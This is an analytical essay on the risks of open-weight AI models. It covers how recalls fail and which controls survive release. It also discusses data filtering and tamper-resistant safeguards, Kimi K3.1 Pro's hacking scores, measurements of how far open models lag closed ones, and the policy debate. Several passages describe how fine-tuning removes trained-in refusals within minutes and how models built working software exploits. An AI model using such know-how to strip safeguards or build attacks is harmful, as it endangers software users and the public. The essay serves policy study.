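A developer that regretted a release could ask other sites to remove their copies, as Meta did after LLaMA leaked. It would also have to deal with fine-tuned versions, which a search for the original file would miss. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, people on Hugging Face increasingly make these versions instead of only using models as released. The developer cannot remove private copies, because a download site may have a record of who downloaded the file but not of what they did with it afterwards.

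A recall would have to be almost perfect to work. If 10,000 people download a model and the developer later persuades 99.9% of them to delete it, ten people still have copies, and any of them can post the file again.

### What the developer loses and what is left

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists the controls a developer permanently loses by publishing a model's weights. The developer can no longer detect and stop misuse, improve the safeguards on copies already released, decide who may use the model, or withdraw it. The developer can publish a corrected version, but anyone who prefers the faulty one can keep it.

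Other controls survive, though each has a gap.

| Remaining control | Who can use it | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving abilities out before release | The developer | People able to train them back in |
| Limits on chips | Governments and chip suppliers | People who already have enough chips |
| Screening of requests | Companies that host the model for customers | People who run their own copy |
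| Removal from download sites | Sites such as Hugging Face | People who have a copy or find another site |
| Laws against hacking, fraud and other misuse | Police and courts | People the police cannot identify or reach |

Hosting companies have more influence over large models than over small ones. Few people own the eight or more specialised chips that Kimi K3 needs, so most have to use it through a hosting company. That company can keep records and refuse requests, much as the operator of a closed model can. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no host can see how people use them.

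The law still applies to a person who attacks a hospital, whichever model they used. *The Open-Weight Paradox* adds that under the European Union's revised product liability rules, companies that deploy a modified model can be liable for defects. It also finds a gap in the EU's AI rules, which give someone who modifies a model a developer's duties only if the change is significant. Removing safeguards takes too little computing to count as significant.

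### Building safeguards into the weights

A closed model can be protected mostly by filters and account checks outside the weights, but an open-weight model has only the safeguards its developer trained into it. Developers usually train models to refuse harmful requests, but AISI says that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. In AISI's tests of recent open-weight models, safeguards were barely an obstacle.

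A more durable approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material in the first place. The developer removes documents on topics such as biological weapons from the training text. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered text. The models resisted further training on as much as 300 million tokens of the kind of material removed, and they showed no loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool.

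Filtering works best when the dangerous subject is easy to separate from useful ones. A model can be a good general assistant with little knowledge of how to turn pathogens into weapons. Hacking is much harder to separate from ordinary programming, because someone who understands a piece of software can often figure out how to break it.

Other researchers have tried to train models to resist later modification. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) repeatedly simulated an attacker's retraining while training the model, and adjusted the weights to make such retraining less effective. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of hostile training. Qi and colleagues (2024) re-examined this and another defence, and found that small changes to the test could make an apparently durable safeguard fail.

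A developer cannot change the safeguards in published weights, while an attacker can study them for years and needs to succeed only once. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 AISI finding that anti-tampering techniques were still insufficient and that people could remove safeguards within minutes. Filtering the training data should hold up better, since an attacker has to teach the model something new instead of uncovering what it already knows. Filtering makes misuse harder but does not rule it out.

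### Kimi K3.1 Pro and its hacking score

Moonshot provided a rare test of filtering on a model near the frontier. It announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published the weights on 4 November. The company had noticed that the model was getting better at hacking during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a commentary on the announcement, Maier (2026) explains that Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

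Moonshot then measured the effect with its own test, in which the model must turn recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into working attacks. The model gets three attempts at each flaw. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
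| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without them, the model would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. An attacker who can try more than three times may see little difference.

One reason for the small effect may be that Moonshot started filtering late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with a great deal more training, so it began with whatever K3 had already learned, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning of training. The scores are also for the model as Moonshot released it, before anyone else had trained it further.

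Moonshot argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. According to Maier, it also did not want open weights to push the absolute limit of hacking ability, and it said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. AISI later found the model about level with a closed one from June, which is consistent with that standard. But the standard is relative, so if closed models keep improving, it allows open-weight models to become more dangerous every few months.

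AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro did about as well as Mythos 5 in three simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to do so. Neither model completed the hardest network. Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to selected partners, and five months later anyone could download a model with similar results on these tests.

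Moonshot offered the model as a service for twelve days before publishing the weights, and this delay may prove more useful than the filtering. It had done the same with Kimi K3 in July, and British and American government testers used that interval to examine K3's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A developer can still decide not to publish the weights during such a delay, though eleven or twelve days is not long to find and fix a serious problem.

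### Measuring how far open-weight models trail

Researchers usually express the gap between open-weight and closed models as a period of time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open-weight model's score on a general index, finds the first public closed model that scored at least as high, and counts the days between the two releases as the lag. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its own index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compares the length of the tasks models can complete, using data from the research organisation METR. AISI and Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compare models only on hacking.

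| What the estimate compares | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General score when the weights came out (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| General score on 3 December (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| General score on 3 December, American models (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| General score, average since January 2026 (Epoch AI) | The best at each point | 4 months |
| Length of tasks completed (Mozilla) | Open-weight models in general | About 4.4 months |
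| Hacking, July (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, October (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Some of these differences come from when the researcher measures the lag. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind because its score had not changed. If a new open-weight leader appeared every 90 days, each one 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be about 109 days. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate of four months, so the two estimates disagree less than they seem to.

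The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to new tasks. Every estimate compares open-weight models only with closed models that researchers can test, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

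The same lag can represent a small or large difference in ability, depending on how fast models improve. Mozilla calculates that the task length closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months:

ratio of task lengths = 2<sup>lag ÷ doubling time</sup> = 2<sup>4.4 ÷ 5.5</sup> ≈ 1.74

The best closed models can therefore complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open-weight models can. If the length of tasks closed models can complete doubled every three months, the ratio would be about 2.8 for the same lag.

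Mozilla also finds that open-weight models have been doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open-weight models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems unlikely, because repeating a result is easier than producing it first, and open-weight developers would lose that advantage as they caught up. AISI found in December that the gap in hacking had stayed roughly the same since July.

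### GLM-5.2 and the June shutdown

In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI gave away GLM-5.2 while Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline under an American export-control order. GLM-5.2 was not equal to the two Anthropic models.

GLM-5.2 appears to have come out in mid-June, a few days after the order of 12 June. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, places it 3.4 months after GPT-5.4, which came out on 5 March. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* doesn't give a release date, but describes GLM-5.2 as attracting wide attention over a weekend when officials were still debating how to let Anthropic's models return.

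However, Axios compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model the order did not cover. yaroslavvb rated GLM-5.2 equal to GPT-5.4 on a general index. In AISI's hacking tests, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, from February, on short tasks, but only Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on long simulated attacks. None of these comparisons shows GLM-5.2 matching Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 in AISI's tests was K3.1 Pro, whose weights were published 148 days after Mythos 5's release.

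GLM-5.2 still mattered to people who could not get help elsewhere, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the July intrusion.

### The case for restricting release

People who favour restriction argue that nobody can reverse a release, so a government can correct the mistake of blocking a harmless model but not the mistake of allowing a dangerous one. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it warned that abilities like the model's would soon spread beyond people committed to using them safely, and that the consequences "could be severe". The podcast host Rob Wiblin said that if criminals or hostile states got the model, "it would be an actual disaster". Lambert (2026) quotes both warnings in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, but disagrees with them.

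Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.3, released in August, built working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. A criminal can afford that, and no operator can cut off their access by closing an account. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped the government testers develop attacks without objecting.

Supporters of restriction need to show only that some ability is dangerous enough to justify stopping a release, not that every open-weight model is dangerous. Their argument seems strongest for biology, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes months at best, while a software company can often fix a flaw within days and send the fix to its users.

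The argument for stopping people from downloading weights that are already public is much weaker. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* reports that in July the American government was considering trade block-lists, security warnings and an executive order aimed at open models, especially Chinese ones. Mozilla reports that by September Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. An American ban would have bound American companies and hospitals, including those using the models for defence, but not a criminal group abroad. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only "at the right chokepoints".

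### The case for open weights

Microsoft published an open letter in July 2026 in response to the threat of such a ban. Its signatories compare open weights with open-source software, which many businesses and the American military already depend on. They deny that keeping models closed makes them safe, and write that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Willison counts 235 companies among the signatories, with OpenAI joining later.

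AISI warns about the risks of open weights but also relies on them for some of its safety research. It lists other benefits, such as keeping private data on the user's own machines and having a model that no provider can alter or withdraw. The June shutdown made the value of that last benefit clearer.

Other supporters care more about people the closed market does not serve. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone with no signal. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, 30 of them with AI chips. The paper, by an adviser to a regional government in Brazil, argues that restrictions would push people in other countries towards unsupervised channels or deeper dependence on foreign companies.

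These examples mostly involve small models or models far from the frontier. A government could leave these models unregulated and still restrict the release of a model that excels at hacking. The examples are good reasons against a general ban, but they do not show that a developer should publish every model it trains.

In early October, Lambert wrote that if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos as open weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought GLM-5.3 had by then crossed the same threshold as Mythos, and he saw little public evidence of change more than a month after its release.

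A series of serious vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", followed later that month. Lambert largely stood by his position but wrote that he was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. He now expects an expensive period of adjustment. The disclosures do not settle the argument, because defenders also use AI to find flaws, and a count of disclosures does not show who found the flaws or with which model. The evidence so far counts against the prediction of immediate disaster, but it covers only a few months and includes almost nothing about biology.

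Closed developers have money at stake, as do many of the letter's signatories. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier* is sceptical of closed developers that describe open models as the danger and their own products as the defence.

### If an open equivalent is only months away

Some people argue that guarding a closed model has little point because an open-weight model will match it within months. The argument holds only if the open model is a real equivalent, arrives whatever happens to the closed weights, and arrives so soon that the delay is worthless.

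Two models with the same general score can differ greatly in a dangerous ability such as hacking. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when its weights came out. The Decoder reports that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at hacking in joint British and American tests. K3.1 Pro narrowed that gap within a few months, so such a weakness may not last. But a government deciding how closely to guard a model should look at the lag in the relevant ability, which for hacking has usually been longer than the general lag.

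The lag also depends partly on the controls that are supposedly futile. If someone stole a frontier model and posted its weights, the lag for that model would fall to zero. Protecting the weights prevents this, and measures against distillation and limits on chips may slow rivals further. A four-month lag therefore doesn't show that protection makes no difference, because the lag could be shorter without it. The measured lag also excludes models that companies use only internally.

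The value of a few months' lag depends on how people use the time. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before everyone else gets the same abilities. If these defenders could repair half of the remaining serious flaws in important software every two months, half the original flaws would remain when an equivalent open-weight model appeared after a two-month lag. About 18% would remain after a five-month lag.

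Real repairs are less regular than the calculation assumes, and many organisations install them late. Some flaws are in equipment that nobody updates. The calculation also assumes that defenders can use the closed model during that time. Under the June order, even approved defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks of the 148 days before K3.1 Pro's weights were released. A control that blocks defenders as well as attackers reduces the head start it is meant to give defenders.

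The lag between closed and open models helps much less against a harm that nobody can prepare for. If a closed model could help someone make a biological weapon and no defence was likely within a five-month lag, the lag would only postpone the danger. Besides controlling the closed model, someone would have to persuade every developer capable of building an equivalent not to publish it, or to leave the dangerous ability out.

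Guarding closed weights cannot keep an ability scarce for years while other developers continue to publish theirs. But delaying its spread is still useful, particularly for hacking, where defenders can do a great deal in four or five months.

### Will developers keep publishing?

Every estimate of the lag assumes that someone will keep publishing models near the frontier. No one is obliged to, and training such models is expensive. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, treats the long-term outlook for open models as a question of economics more than ability. A developer that publishes its weights lets other companies sell access to the same model. It can still earn money from its own service, but competition limits what it can charge.

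Developers have moved both towards and away from publishing weights. According to Epoch AI's data, Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a service in 2025 while publishing smaller Qwen models, and Meta released Muse Spark only as a service in April 2026 after years of publishing Llama. But Mozilla reports that a major American developer returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, and Amazon published the weights of Ergo on 1 December. Ergo trails by about six months, so if the Chinese developers stopped publishing, the lag would roughly double on Raschka's measure once K3.1 Pro was out of date.

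Chinese developers have a clear commercial reason to publish. Axios notes that open models could attract companies looking for alternatives to expensive American ones. That reason would weaken if a developer had enough customers to earn more from a closed model. American chip rules could slow these developers or make publication a breach of their licence conditions. The Chinese government might also decide some models are too valuable or too dangerous to share.

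Moonshot's decision to trim K3.1 Pro suggests that developers could continue to publish weights but hold back particular abilities. Moonshot's first attempt removed little. A developer that filtered from the start of training might do better, but its model would be worse at some legitimate work, and customers could switch to a rival that had filtered nothing. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash already scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's own hacking test.

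If every developer stopped publishing weights tomorrow, open models would fall further behind closed ones by about a day each day. The weights already published would still be available, and people would keep improving them through fine-tuning and better software. Openly available models would therefore remain at least as capable at hacking as K3.1 Pro, and defenders would have to plan for that whatever developers did next.
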